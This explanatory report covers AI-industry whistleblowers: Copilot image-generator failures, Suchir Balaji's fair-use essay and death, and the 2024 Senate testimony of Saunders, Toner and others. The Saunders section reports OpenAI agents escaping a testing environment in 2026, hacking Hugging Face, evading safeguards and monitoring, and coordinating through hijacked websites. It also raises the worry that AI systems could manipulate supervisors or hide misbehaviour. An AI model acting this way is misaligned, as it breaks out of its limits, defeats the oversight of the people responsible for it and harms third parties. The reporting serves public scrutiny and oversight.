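CNBC generated similar images with Copilot, according to Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes*. Avram Piltch, an editor who had been testing image generators for about a year, also tried Copilot Designer on 6 March. He reports in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* that it drew a pistol decorated in the style of Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. When he typed "Jewish boss" several times, it produced a series of antisemitic stereotypes.

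Piltch was writing an opinion piece and did not report trying "car accident", so his results support the broader complaint that the safeguards were poor. CNBC's results are closer to Jones's. Together, the two sets of results put this case among those with the strongest kind of record. However, Microsoft soon changed the tool, so anyone who doubts Jones today can't repeat the test and has to rely on the pictures and on what journalists wrote at the time.

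By 8 March, Copilot was refusing the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. It also refused to draw teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator after employee goes* (2024), which drew on CNBC's reporting, notes that Copilot still produced images of violent car crashes. Users who entered a blocked prompt saw a warning that further violations might lead to automatic suspension, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*.

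These were crude repairs. A student who wanted an ordinary picture of a pro-choice march could no longer ask for it in those words, and whatever had made the model draw demons in response to the phrase was presumably still there.

Jones's complaints may have pushed Microsoft to act. The company had known about the "pro choice" and assault-rifle pictures since his February post at the latest, and it blocked the prompts within two days of the news coverage. The blocked phrases had reportedly produced the images in that coverage, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Microsoft did not credit Jones. GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* quotes the company's statement to CNBC that it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments, and putting additional controls in place". Microsoft had also begun tightening its safeguards after the Taylor Swift pictures, with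 measures that AIWI reports included blocked prompts and suspended accounts. Some of the March changes may therefore have been planned already. The letters and images show what the tool did and when Jones complained, but Microsoft's reasons for acting could only be established from its internal messages, which nobody outside the company has seen.

No regulator is known to have acted, and AIWI found no public sign that the FTC or Microsoft's board had taken up Jones's requests. The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have questioned Microsoft privately. Jones had met staff of the Senate's commerce committee in February, but AIWI's *AI and tech whistleblowers stories* credits only two of its six named cases with significant influence on new legislation, and his is not one of them. If his letter to the FTC had any effect, it was probably through press coverage.

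Sexual images have continued to cause problems for Copilot. In September 2026, Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images* summarised a 404 Media investigation of contractors who rate the tool's answers. The contractors described a stream of explicit requests, and their task was to judge how well Copilot had responded, not to flag the content. These users had asked for sexual material, whereas Jones had mainly complained that people got it without asking.

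### Jones after the letters

Jones does not seem to have published a later account of how Microsoft treated him. The best available source is AIWI, which says in an undated case study that he still works at Microsoft as a principal software engineering manager. Its overview of cases, last updated in March 2026, also lists him as working there. AIWI asked all the insiders it named for comment, but not all of them replied, so the information may not come from Jones. His title is not evidence of a promotion, since Windows Central already called him a manager in March 2024.

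Jones is the only one of the six who still works at the company where he raised concerns, according to AIWI. This rules out dismissal but not milder retaliation that outsiders would not see, such as a smaller bonus or a missed promotion. In January 2024 he told GeekWire that he would seek legal protection as a whistleblower if necessary. There is no public sign that he had to, and it is uncertain whether the law would have covered him.

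Jones's relations with OpenAI improved. The company met with him to discuss his concerns and later thanked him publicly for finding another way users could get images it meant to block. Jones replied that OpenAI valued the work of independent researchers.

Google had dismissed Lemoine, who, like Jones, went to congressional staff and the press. Jones may have been safer because his main evidence was a product anyone could use, although the letters he gave CNBC also described internal meetings. He had told his managers about the LinkedIn post and deleted it when they passed on an order to do so. Microsoft may also have realized that firing him in March 2024, when reporters were already testing his claims, would draw more attention to the pictures.

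## Suchir Balaji's copyright critique of OpenAI and his death

Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law in October 2024 and died the next month, aged 26. He set out his argument in a public essay, which readers can assess on its merits regardless of his death. The argument does not explain his death, which the police and the medical examiner concluded was suicide. His parents dispute that conclusion.

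### Four years at OpenAI

Balaji joined OpenAI from the University of California, Berkeley, and worked there for nearly four years. He worked on WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. John Schulman, the co-founder who had recruited him, later wrote that the project would not have succeeded without him. Balaji also helped gather and organise the internet data for GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

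At first, Balaji gave little thought to who owned the data. According to The New York Times' *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law*, he assumed that OpenAI could use anything on the internet, copyrighted or not. "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data," he told the newspaper, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Former OpenAI Employee Condemns the Company's Data Scraping Practices* (2024). After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he thought harder about it and concluded that OpenAI was breaking the law and that products like ChatGPT were damaging the internet.

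Balaji resigned in August 2024. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Staffer Says the Company Is Breaking Copyright Law* quotes him as saying, "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company." His interview with The New York Times and the essay on his personal website are both dated 23 October. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI over the same issue, so it had an interest in what he said. OpenAI replied that it trained its models on publicly available data and that fair use protected the practice.

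Most insiders at AI companies have warned about dangers that no law covers, but Balaji alleged a breach of existing copyright law. He revealed no secrets to prove it. Although he had helped assemble some of ChatGPT's training data, he wrote in his essay that the data is not publicly known, and he relied on published studies instead. Readers therefore don't have to trust him about anything that happened inside OpenAI.

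### The four factors

US copyright law lets authors control the copying of their work, and a company has to copy text in order to train a model on it. Companies without permission usually rely on fair use, a defence set out in section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. A court weighs four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Courts favour a "transformative" use, one with a new purpose, such as quoting a novel in a review.
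2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel gets more protection than a table of facts.
3. The amount and importance of what the user took, compared with the whole work.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The answer depends on the use. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) points out that a research institute that trains a model for non-commercial science may have a better claim than a company that trains one to generate competing products. Balaji also thought no general verdict on generative AI was possible, and he confined his analysis to ChatGPT, though he thought similar arguments would apply to many other products.

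### Market harm and substitution

*When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024) starts with the fourth fair use factor, because Balaji thought it and the first usually matter most. He cites a study that found traffic to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12 percent after ChatGPT's release. People also posted fewer questions on each topic, and the average age of the accounts asking them rose, which suggests newcomers were leaving or not joining. Shares in Chegg, a homework-help company, dropped 40 percent after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth.

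The study found no similar decline on Reddit, and Balaji did not claim that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on Stack Overflow or Chegg.

Lost business alone does not defeat fair use, since a scathing review can ruin a book's sales without infringing its copyright. Balaji therefore turned to the first fair use factor and asked whether ChatGPT causes harm by replacing the originals. He traced this test to *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case about a biography of George Washington. The court distinguished a reviewer who quotes a book to criticise it from a copier whose version takes its place. Balaji also relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Andy Warhol's use of a photograph, under which a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original will probably fail on the first factor unless something else justifies the copying.

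Balaji's own example is a programmer who wants to know why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004. ChatGPT's answer and the one on Stack Overflow use different words, but a programmer who has read one doesn't need the other.

This example also shows the argument's weakest point. Copyright protects an author's expression, not facts such as why computers round decimals. A tutor who learned the reason from Stack Overflow could charge for explaining it, and draw visitors away from the site, without infringing copyright. Sag (2024) builds on this kind of distinction in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, arguing that training is generally a "non-expressive use" and so likely to be fair, provided the model does not pass on the original expression to new audiences.

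Balaji's side can reply that the tutor doesn't start by copying the entire website, as an AI developer does, and that this copying needs a defence whatever the answers look like later. Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, argues that the law does not presume a use to be fair just because the end product infringes nothing. The dispute is thus over whether harm counts when it comes from answers that copy no protected wording. Balaji assumed that it does, and courts have since split on the question.

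His second argument about the market was that using training data without a licence deprives the owner of income, since people now buy and sell such data. OpenAI and Google, for example, had signed agreements to license data from Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, among others. Critics call this argument circular, because the owner has lost a fee only if the company owed one, and it owed nothing if the use was fair. A company might also pay for a licence to get convenient access or to avoid a lawsuit.

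He spent little time on the second factor. Most text on the internet has some copyright protection, so he doubted that this factor would strongly support fair use.

### Measuring what ChatGPT takes

The third factor depends on whether one considers a model's training data or its output. OpenAI copied whole works for training, which counts against it, but ChatGPT almost never reproduces a whole work, which counts in its favour. Balaji thought the second view too generous because copyright protects an author's creative choices, and someone who copies a page and changes a few words has still taken most of them. He used information theory to try to measure how many such choices end up in ChatGPT's answers.

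The unit is the bit, which represents one choice between two options. Entropy is the average number of bits in a piece of text, and it is low when the text is easy to predict. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, estimated that ordinary English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

Let X be the training data and Y the model's output. The information they share, called mutual information, is

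I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the output before anyone knows which training data the model had. H(Y|X) is what remains once the training data is known. horenbergerb (2025), in *Paper Review*, gives the equivalent formula H(X) − H(X|Y) and a simple case: if Y is just X doubled, then Y determines X completely and contains all of its information. Balaji divided the shared information by the information in the original to get what he called relative mutual information (RMI):

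RMI = I(X;Y) / H(X)

H(Y|X) is fairly easy to estimate from a finished model. H(Y) is not, because it covers the outputs of models trained on every possible dataset. Balaji got round this by assuming that H(Y) is at least as large as H(X). Putting H(X) in its place gives a lower limit:

RMI ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

Under this formula, the more predictable an answer is, the more of it comes from the training data. Balaji assumed 0.95 bits per character for ordinary English, so a 200-character text would contain 190 bits. If a ChatGPT answer of that length has only 0.19 bits per character, it contains 38 bits, and the share from the training data is 1 − 38/190, or 80 percent.

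Balaji illustrated the idea with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which he trained further on some of Shakespeare's works. After one pass through the text, the model continued the prompt "First Citizen:" with new but incoherent text. After five passes, it mixed memorised and new phrases, and after ten it reproduced the beginning of *Coriolanus*.

He then applied the formula to several ChatGPT answers and estimated that between 73 and 94 percent of them corresponded to information in the training data. He attributed these high figures mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model's answers less random by training it further towards the ones people rate highly.

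### Why the percentages are unreliable

The value of 0.95 is the midpoint of Shannon's range. His lower estimate would reduce the 80 percent in the example to 68, which is still a large share, and his higher one would raise it to 85.

The assumption about H(Y) causes a much larger error. If a program answers every question with "yes", whatever data its makers used, its output is perfectly predictable, so Balaji's lower limit is 100 percent even though the program has taken nothing from the data. Something similar can happen with ChatGPT if models trained on different samples of the internet would all give nearly the same 200-character answer. If H(Y) is then 50 bits rather than 190 or more, the shared information is 50 − 38, or 12 bits, and the true share is about 6 percent. Models trained on almost any sample would
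 give the same answer about a well-known fact such as the capital of France. Balaji's shortcut attributes nearly all of that answer to the training data, when the share under the full formula is close to zero.

He acknowledged that training on human feedback might lower H(Y) and make his figures too high. ChatGPT has had this training, so the assumption is least safe for the model he applied it to.

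Even an accurate percentage would not answer the legal question, because the third fair-use factor concerns how much of a particular work the company used, while Balaji's figures describe how much of an answer came from the whole body of training data. A 200-character answer can't contain 80 percent of a novel. It might draw a tiny amount from each of a million pages, and much of that could be facts and common phrases that nobody owns.

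An expert for the authors who sued Anthropic took a view similar to Balaji's, describing training as compressing expressive content into a model. Sag's *The Fallacy of Compression* calls the idea of compression "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading".

In the original newspaper report, Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies, disagreed with Balaji's conclusion. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer, later told Fortune that the essay read like the work of "a really smart non-lawyer". Balaji called his calculation "a pretty rough analysis" and left exact measurement to future research. His more modest claim, that some protected expression reaches the models' output, has held up better. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) notes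 that the court found this went beyond German law's exception for text and data mining.

### What US courts have decided since

When Balaji wrote, no US court had decided whether training an AI model was fair use. In 2025, federal judges ruled in three cases against other companies. In February, Thomson Reuters won most of its case against Ross Intelligence, which had copied summaries from the Westlaw legal database to build a competing search tool. In June, Anthropic and Meta largely defeated book authors on whether training itself was fair use.

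The June rulings went against Balaji on the purpose of the copying. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Copyhype (2025) objects that Alsup used "transformative" in its everyday sense. On this view, a transformative use in copyright law has to relate back to the original work, as a parody or a review does, and a new technology does not qualify just by being impressive. The objection has force, but judges in generative model cases have so far not accepted it. The Ross decision is closer to Balaji's reasoning, because the judge gave weight to direct competition with Westlaw. However, Ross's tool did not generate text, and the company has appealed.

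The judges split over market harm. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce competing books. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence. But he wrote at length that others might well win if they could prove "market dilution", in which AI-generated text floods the market and reduces sales of human work, even if no single output copies anything. This is very close to Balaji's point about Stack Overflow. A plaintiff would still need better evidence than a fall in traffic, because readers may leave a website for reasons unrelated to protected expression.

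Courts have also split on Balaji's argument about licences. Both June judges refused to count lost fees for training as harm, but the judge in the Ross case took into account a potential market for AI training data.

The largest payment concerned pirated books, which Balaji's essay does not mention. Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had acquired lawfully, but he did not extend that ruling to downloading and keeping pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The settlement therefore doesn't confirm Balaji's view that training itself broke the law, and it does not bind other courts.

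The New York Times' lawsuit may produce a more direct test. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and showed ChatGPT reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had used contrived prompts. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed, and in January 2026 he upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The conversations could show how often ordinary users get answers that replace an article, which Balaji had no public data to measure. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still explained the American position through the three decisions of 2025 and called the question of market effect open. Whether OpenAI's training was fair use also seems undecided.

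### Ed Newton-Rex and licensed training

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, left an AI company over this question before Balaji did. He led the audio team at Stability AI, best known for its image generator Stable Diffusion, and resigned in November 2023 because the company had told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted work was fair use. Like Balaji, he stressed the fourth factor, arguing that AI models were producing work that competed with the originals.

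Newton-Rex had an advantage in making his case because his team had trained its music generator, Stable Audio, on licensed music, so he could point to a working product made the way he recommended. He also avoided the hardest part of Balaji's argument. He did not need to calculate how much of a song came from any particular source, because his objection depended on whether the musicians had agreed.

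In January 2024 he founded Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI companies whose training data is licensed or otherwise used with permission. A company that relies on fair use can't qualify. That March it certified a language model trained on legal documents. The model was far smaller than those behind ChatGPT, and it doesn't show that anyone could license enough text to build a general chatbot.

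Certification does not depend on how the courts rule, and customers who care about consent can act on it now. But it is voluntary, so it puts little pressure on a company whose customers don't ask for it. In October 2024, the day before Balaji's interview appeared, Newton-Rex also published a statement against unlicensed training, signed by more than 10,000 people in the creative industries.

### Balaji's death

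On 18 November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times named Balaji in a court filing as one of several people, including other current and former OpenAI employees, who might have documents relevant to the newspaper's case against the company. Being listed meant only that he might hold useful material, though he had said he would testify against OpenAI and news reports often call him a witness. OpenAI would have had its own copies of most of what he wrote at work.

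His parents last heard from him on 22 November. When he stopped answering messages, they asked the police to check on him, and officers found him dead in his San Francisco apartment on 26 November. KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower sue San Francisco over son's unexpected death* reports that the medical examiner concluded the next day that it was suicide. (The report wrongly describes him as an OpenAI employee at the time; he had left three months earlier.) The police told CNBC they had found no evidence of foul play, according to Fortune (2024). The San Jose Mercury News first reported his death on 13 December, and OpenAI said it was "devastated".

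His parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, rejected the finding. They said that he had been cheerful about two weeks earlier and had left no note, and that the condition of the apartment did not fit the official account. They hired private investigators and paid for a second autopsy, which they said pointed to homicide but did not release. One of their lawyers, Kevin Rooney, told KQED, "We believe that it was a homicide", but another said of the private autopsy that he "would not characterize it as conclusively proving murder".

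The case drew attention from people who had not examined the evidence. Elon Musk, who was in a long feud with Sam Altman, replied to a post by Ramarao, saying that the death did not seem like a suicide. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, called for a full and transparent investigation without taking a position on the cause.

On 31 January 2025, Balaji's parents sued San Francisco under public records law. In their petition, they said they had been "stymied at every turn" in seeking information. The suit asked for records, so even a complete victory would not have been a ruling on how their son died.

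The police and the medical examiner released their reports two weeks later, on 14 February. Fortune (2025) reports that they found no signs of forced entry and no bruising or other injuries. The police also noted that the apartment's only door was bolted from the inside. The official report differs on the main physical point that the parents had taken from the private autopsy.

Two public offices have published their findings, while the strongest evidence against those findings remains private. Official findings can be wrong, and the long delay in releasing these gave the family good reason to complain. But anyone who believes that another person killed Balaji has to explain the bolted door, and outsiders can't check whether the unpublished autopsy does. He died a month after the interview and eight days after the court filing, which explains why people became suspicious but is not evidence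 of a crime or of his state of mind.

Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI or anyone else was involved in his death. In April 2025 the police and the medical examiner still stood by their conclusion, and no court is known to have found otherwise.

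## Sworn testimony to the US Senate in September 2024

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the Right to Warn letter, criticised the company under oath on 17 September 2024, five weeks before Balaji's interview appeared. He testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Three other insiders appeared with him: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director; David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta; and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed in 2021.

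This was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to Senator Blumenthal's office. Sam Altman had testified at an earlier one. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, remarking that the executives who testified always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said. Saunders also had a financial interest, but his was a reason to keep quiet. In June he had told TIME that speaking out might cost him access to vested equity worth millions of dollars, although OpenAI had assured him it did not intend to enforce his non-disparagement agreement.

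### What an oath adds

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, swore in all four witnesses. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, which makes their accounts of what they did or saw more credible. That risk adds little credibility to their opinions, and they can't be prosecuted for an honest forecast that turns out wrong.

Only senators asked questions at the hearing, so OpenAI's lawyers could not cross-examine Saunders as they could have in court. The senators had five minutes each per round, and several used the time to seek support for bills they already favoured. Blumenthal said at one point that all four witnesses had left their companies over safety concerns, and neither Mitchell nor Toner corrected him. His statement was wrong about Mitchell, whom Google had fired, and misleading about Toner, who had lost her seat on the board.

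The invitation to testify did not release the witnesses from their contracts. Toner told Hawley that she would answer as fully as she could without breaching her confidentiality obligations, and she took her main examples from incidents the press had already reported.

### What Saunders had seen for himself

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on the team that became Superalignment, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He describes helping to develop a technique in which one language model spots another's mistakes, in a profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He then worked on using models to explain what happens inside other models, and was managing four people by the time he resigned on 15 February 2024. He later said on a podcast that he had not wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI" (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI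 Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*). A person in his job would know how the research was done and which systems engineers could reach, but not necessarily what executives or security staff were planning.

His most serious factual claim, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), was that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numbers that make it up. Saunders did not allege that anyone had done this. He gave no dates, and he did not describe the vulnerabilities, which was sensible if any were still unfixed. No senator asked him when they had existed or whether OpenAI had fixed them.

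OpenAI does not seem to have answered this claim directly. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published the day before the hearing, promised more "internal information segmentation", which means limiting what each employee can access, and more staff for its round-the-clock security teams. Segmentation is the obvious remedy for the weakness Saunders described, but many companies use it routinely, and OpenAI did not admit to any past failing. That July, a spokeswoman had rejected an account of the company's security by another former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* (2024).

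Saunders was worried about employees taking an AI system out of OpenAI, but other evidence about the company's security involves different weaknesses. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that intruders took details of the company's technology from a staff forum in 2023 but did not get into the systems where it builds and keeps its models. In September 2026 Casar (2026), a Democratic member of the House, wrote to Altman that OpenAI's own answers about a set of incidents that summer revealed "significant security errors", including improper sandboxing. Sandboxing means sealing off the environment in which a program runs, in this case to keep an AI system contained.

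His claim therefore remains untested, though it is probably true. He was describing his own access, he risked prosecution for lying, and OpenAI could use its records to disprove a false claim. The figure of "hundreds" is less certain because it depends on what he knew about his colleagues' permissions.

Saunders also told the subcommittee about the exit agreement he had signed to keep his equity. The agreement's terms had become public that May. In a letter to five senators at the end of July, OpenAI had repeated its promise not to enforce the non-disparagement terms unless they were mutual, according to NDTV (2024).

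### His judgements about OpenAI's priorities

The Superalignment team no longer existed when Saunders testified. He told the subcommittee that its leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". The departures are documented, but the reasons for them are harder to establish. Daniel Kokotajlo had claimed in August that nearly half of the staff who once worked on long-term risks had left, according to Fortune (2025). Saunders may be right about Jan Leike, the team leader who had been his manager, because Leike publicly blamed the company's priorities when he left. But Ilya Sutskever, the other leader, had not explained his departure, so Saunders may have been guessing at his reasons.

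In its July letter, OpenAI told the senators it would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research over several years. Altman then described this as a commitment to safety work "across the entire company". OpenAI could have kept this company-wide promise even if Saunders was right that one team didn't get what it needed.

He also accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting the speed of deployment ahead of rigour. When Blumenthal asked about incentives, he said the company would tell customers when a product was going to ship, and the amount of safety work then depended on the time left and on office politics. He added that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that would reduce "research velocity".

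OpenAI had already rejected a similar complaint that year about the testing of one of its models. "We didn't cut corners on our safety process," a spokeswoman said, according to the Press Herald (2024), though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Both sides may have been describing the same events, since a team can rush through every required test without having time to follow up an odd result, and there is no agreed measure of "rigour".

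David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, later came to much the same conclusion as Saunders. He resigned in 2026 and wrote that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson's account supports Saunders's because he had a better view of the launches, but it is still a judgement about how much care is enough.

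### The three-year forecast

Saunders thought it plausible that someone could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in as little as three years. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Part of his evidence was o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He said it had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science contest to winning a gold medal, and that he had trained for years at school for the same contest. This was striking progress, but only in one skill, and most paid work does not consist of well-defined puzzles.

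At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses when they thought AI would be as smart as people. Saunders instead said that when he had thought about it, he had seen at least a 10 percent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, though he expected it would probably take longer. He linked this estimate to his decision to leave, so he may have been counting from early 2024 rather than from the hearing.

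*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) reported that many people inside the leading companies expected AGI within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. Blumenthal mentioned both timelines in his opening remarks but called one to three years "the latest prediction", which presented the shortest timeline as something like a current estimate. Mitchell told him that she did not know what it meant for a machine to have human-level intelligence, and that she preferred systems built and tested for particular tasks.

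OpenAI had little reason to dispute a short timetable for AGI, since building it is the company's stated aim. It had told reporters in June that it believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

Saunders's forecast covers the three years ending in September 2027, so the forecast cannot be judged yet. Even if the event has not happened by then, that would not refute him, because he gave it only a 10 percent chance. The specific dangers he named are more informative.

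One concern was that AI systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she testified. An agent had escaped from its testing environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Saunders had told the senators that future systems might also find ways to manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour. In a letter to Altman in September 2026, Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that the agents had tried to evade OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring more extensively than the company had first disclosed, and had hijacked public websites to coordinate.

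The kind of attack Saunders described therefore happened less than two years later. However, he had spoken of catastrophic harm, and the break-in at Hugging Face was not a catastrophe. It also does not show that anyone has built AGI, since a system can be good at breaking into computers and still be unable to do most jobs.

The incident also bears on his doubt that OpenAI would "be ready in time". After the breach, the company told two House Democrats that its engineers were building a way to shut AI systems down automatically. OpenAI did not have this control in place when its agents attacked, so it was not fully prepared, whatever else it had done.

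Saunders's other example was biological weapons. He told the senators that o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and that it was the first system to show steps towards this kind of risk. He had left OpenAI seven months before it announced o1, and the company had published its own risk evaluations of the model, so his claim was not inside knowledge. No publicly known case confirms his larger fear, that AI would help someone create a new biological weapon.

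### Toner and the board

Toner joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2021 while working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. In November 2023 she was one of the directors who voted to remove Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and she lost her seat. Unlike an employee, who needs somebody with power to act on a concern, Toner belonged to the body that had that power. The board used it, but its decision was reversed. Her removal looks more like defeat in a struggle for control than retaliation. It also gave her a personal stake in showing that the board had been right.

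The new board took Altman's side. It hired the law firm WilmerHale, which found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Two of the new directors wrote that they had found him highly forthcoming. They were describing their dealings with him after the crisis, so their account does not contradict what Toner said about the years before it.

She told the senators that she had learned on the board "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she said that while she was a director, Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of the deployment safety board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to coordinate such decisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan had apparently raised the same episode in a letter to Altman that August. They described it as a test of an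 unreleased version of GPT-4, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

Toner's other example was the model GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event. Staff had complained that they could not fully carry out the company's safety commitments before the launch. Toner had already left the board, so her testimony on this point was based only on what she had heard or read.

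Hawley pressed Toner hardest on Altman, whom she had accused earlier that year of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Hawley read out Altman's assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before each release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but she thought the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. She would not say outright that OpenAI was doing too little. She had serious concerns if the company's boldest predictions about its own progress were correct, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were not.

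These answers probably disappointed Hawley, but they make her a more credible witness, because someone who only wanted to settle a score with Altman would likely have supported the charge that he misled the Senate.

### Harris and Mitchell

Harris had worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, on teams that dealt with election interference and responsible AI. He testified that neither team still existed, and he called voluntary self-regulation a myth. He repeated an industry joke that compares technology companies to people running from a bear, the regulator, where each company only has to outrun a competitor. While helping to draft bills on deepfakes in California, he had watched lobbyists persuade legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute, which made a duty optional.

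Mitchell said that safety staff seldom rise to positions where they could change a company, because managers promote people for launching products and nobody can point to the bad headlines that a careful employee prevented. Harris had heard the same at Facebook. Mitchell also said that she had needed to work out for herself when whistleblowing would break her confidentiality agreement, and that employees still found no information about this inside their companies.

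Stanford researchers had found that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on a dataset containing images of child sexual abuse. Harris testified that Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, was still hosting versions of it. Mitchell, who was appearing in a personal capacity, replied that she had not known and wanted to follow it up. This was the closest any witness at the hearing came to testing what another company insider knew.

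### Proposals, laws and careers

Saunders wanted the government to name a contact for worried employees, someone who understood the technology and could act. He asked Congress to protect people who reported serious risks to society, not only those who reported suspected lawbreaking. Toner supported him, saying that because so little of AI development was regulated, an employee had to guess whether a concern was financial enough for the securities regulator to cover. Saunders also proposed mandatory outside testing before and after release, with the results shared, and an independent body to oversee the testing.

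OpenAI held that much of this already existed. It had told Congress that employees had ways to raise concerns, and its September statement mentioned agreements with the US and British AI safety institutes and promised to look for more independent testing. But OpenAI could withdraw from such arrangements, and outsiders depended on it for access. Blumenthal's 2026 letter cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of that summer's failures.

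No bill is publicly known to cite the hearing. Blumenthal and Hawley had already drafted their framework for licensing and oversight, and the witnesses supported it without having seen the text of a bill. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which fits what Saunders had asked for. But Grassley was interested in the issue before the hearing. His staff spoke to OpenAI twice in July 2024, and he wrote to the company about its restrictive agreements in August (Grassley, 2024), so the testimony can at most have strengthened his case.

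In June, Saunders had told TIME that Altman felt the need to sit on every body that might oversee him. On the day of the hearing, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman had left one such body, the company's safety committee, which gained the power to delay launches. OpenAI had already announced this on 16 September after a 90-day review, so the testimony can't have caused it. Altman kept his seat on the full board, which shares oversight of launches with the committee.

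None of the four appears to have been penalised for testifying. They had all left the companies they criticised, so those companies could not fire them, and there are no reports that OpenAI interfered with Saunders's equity. He later worked for METR, which now lists him as former staff, and it is unclear where he works today. Mitchell was working at Hugging Face and Harris at the University of California, Berkeley when they testified, and neither seems to have lost a job over it.

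Toner testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025 and returned to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 to discuss how Chinese companies keep up with American ones. In 2024 she had called China "far from being poised to overtake the United States" and argued that competition was a poor excuse for avoiding regulation. Toner (2026) still described Chinese companies as following American ones quickly, and warned against assuming that their progress came only from copying.

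## Resignations with a public statement, 2024 to mid-2026

When people resign from an AI company and explain why on social media or in a newspaper, their statements are better evidence of their motives than of events inside the company. They do not speak under oath or answer questions from senators, outsiders can rarely check what happened, and the company seldom discusses it in detail.

Some of these statements report a specific fact, such as a team not getting the computing power it needed. If such a claim is false, the company's records could show that. Others express a general fear. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had led safety research for product launches at OpenAI, announced that he had left and was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", as Fortune reported. He thought that even a responsible company was stuck in a race with others that might cut corners. OpenAI could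 hardly dispute Adler's account of his own fear, which gave outsiders little information about the company.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

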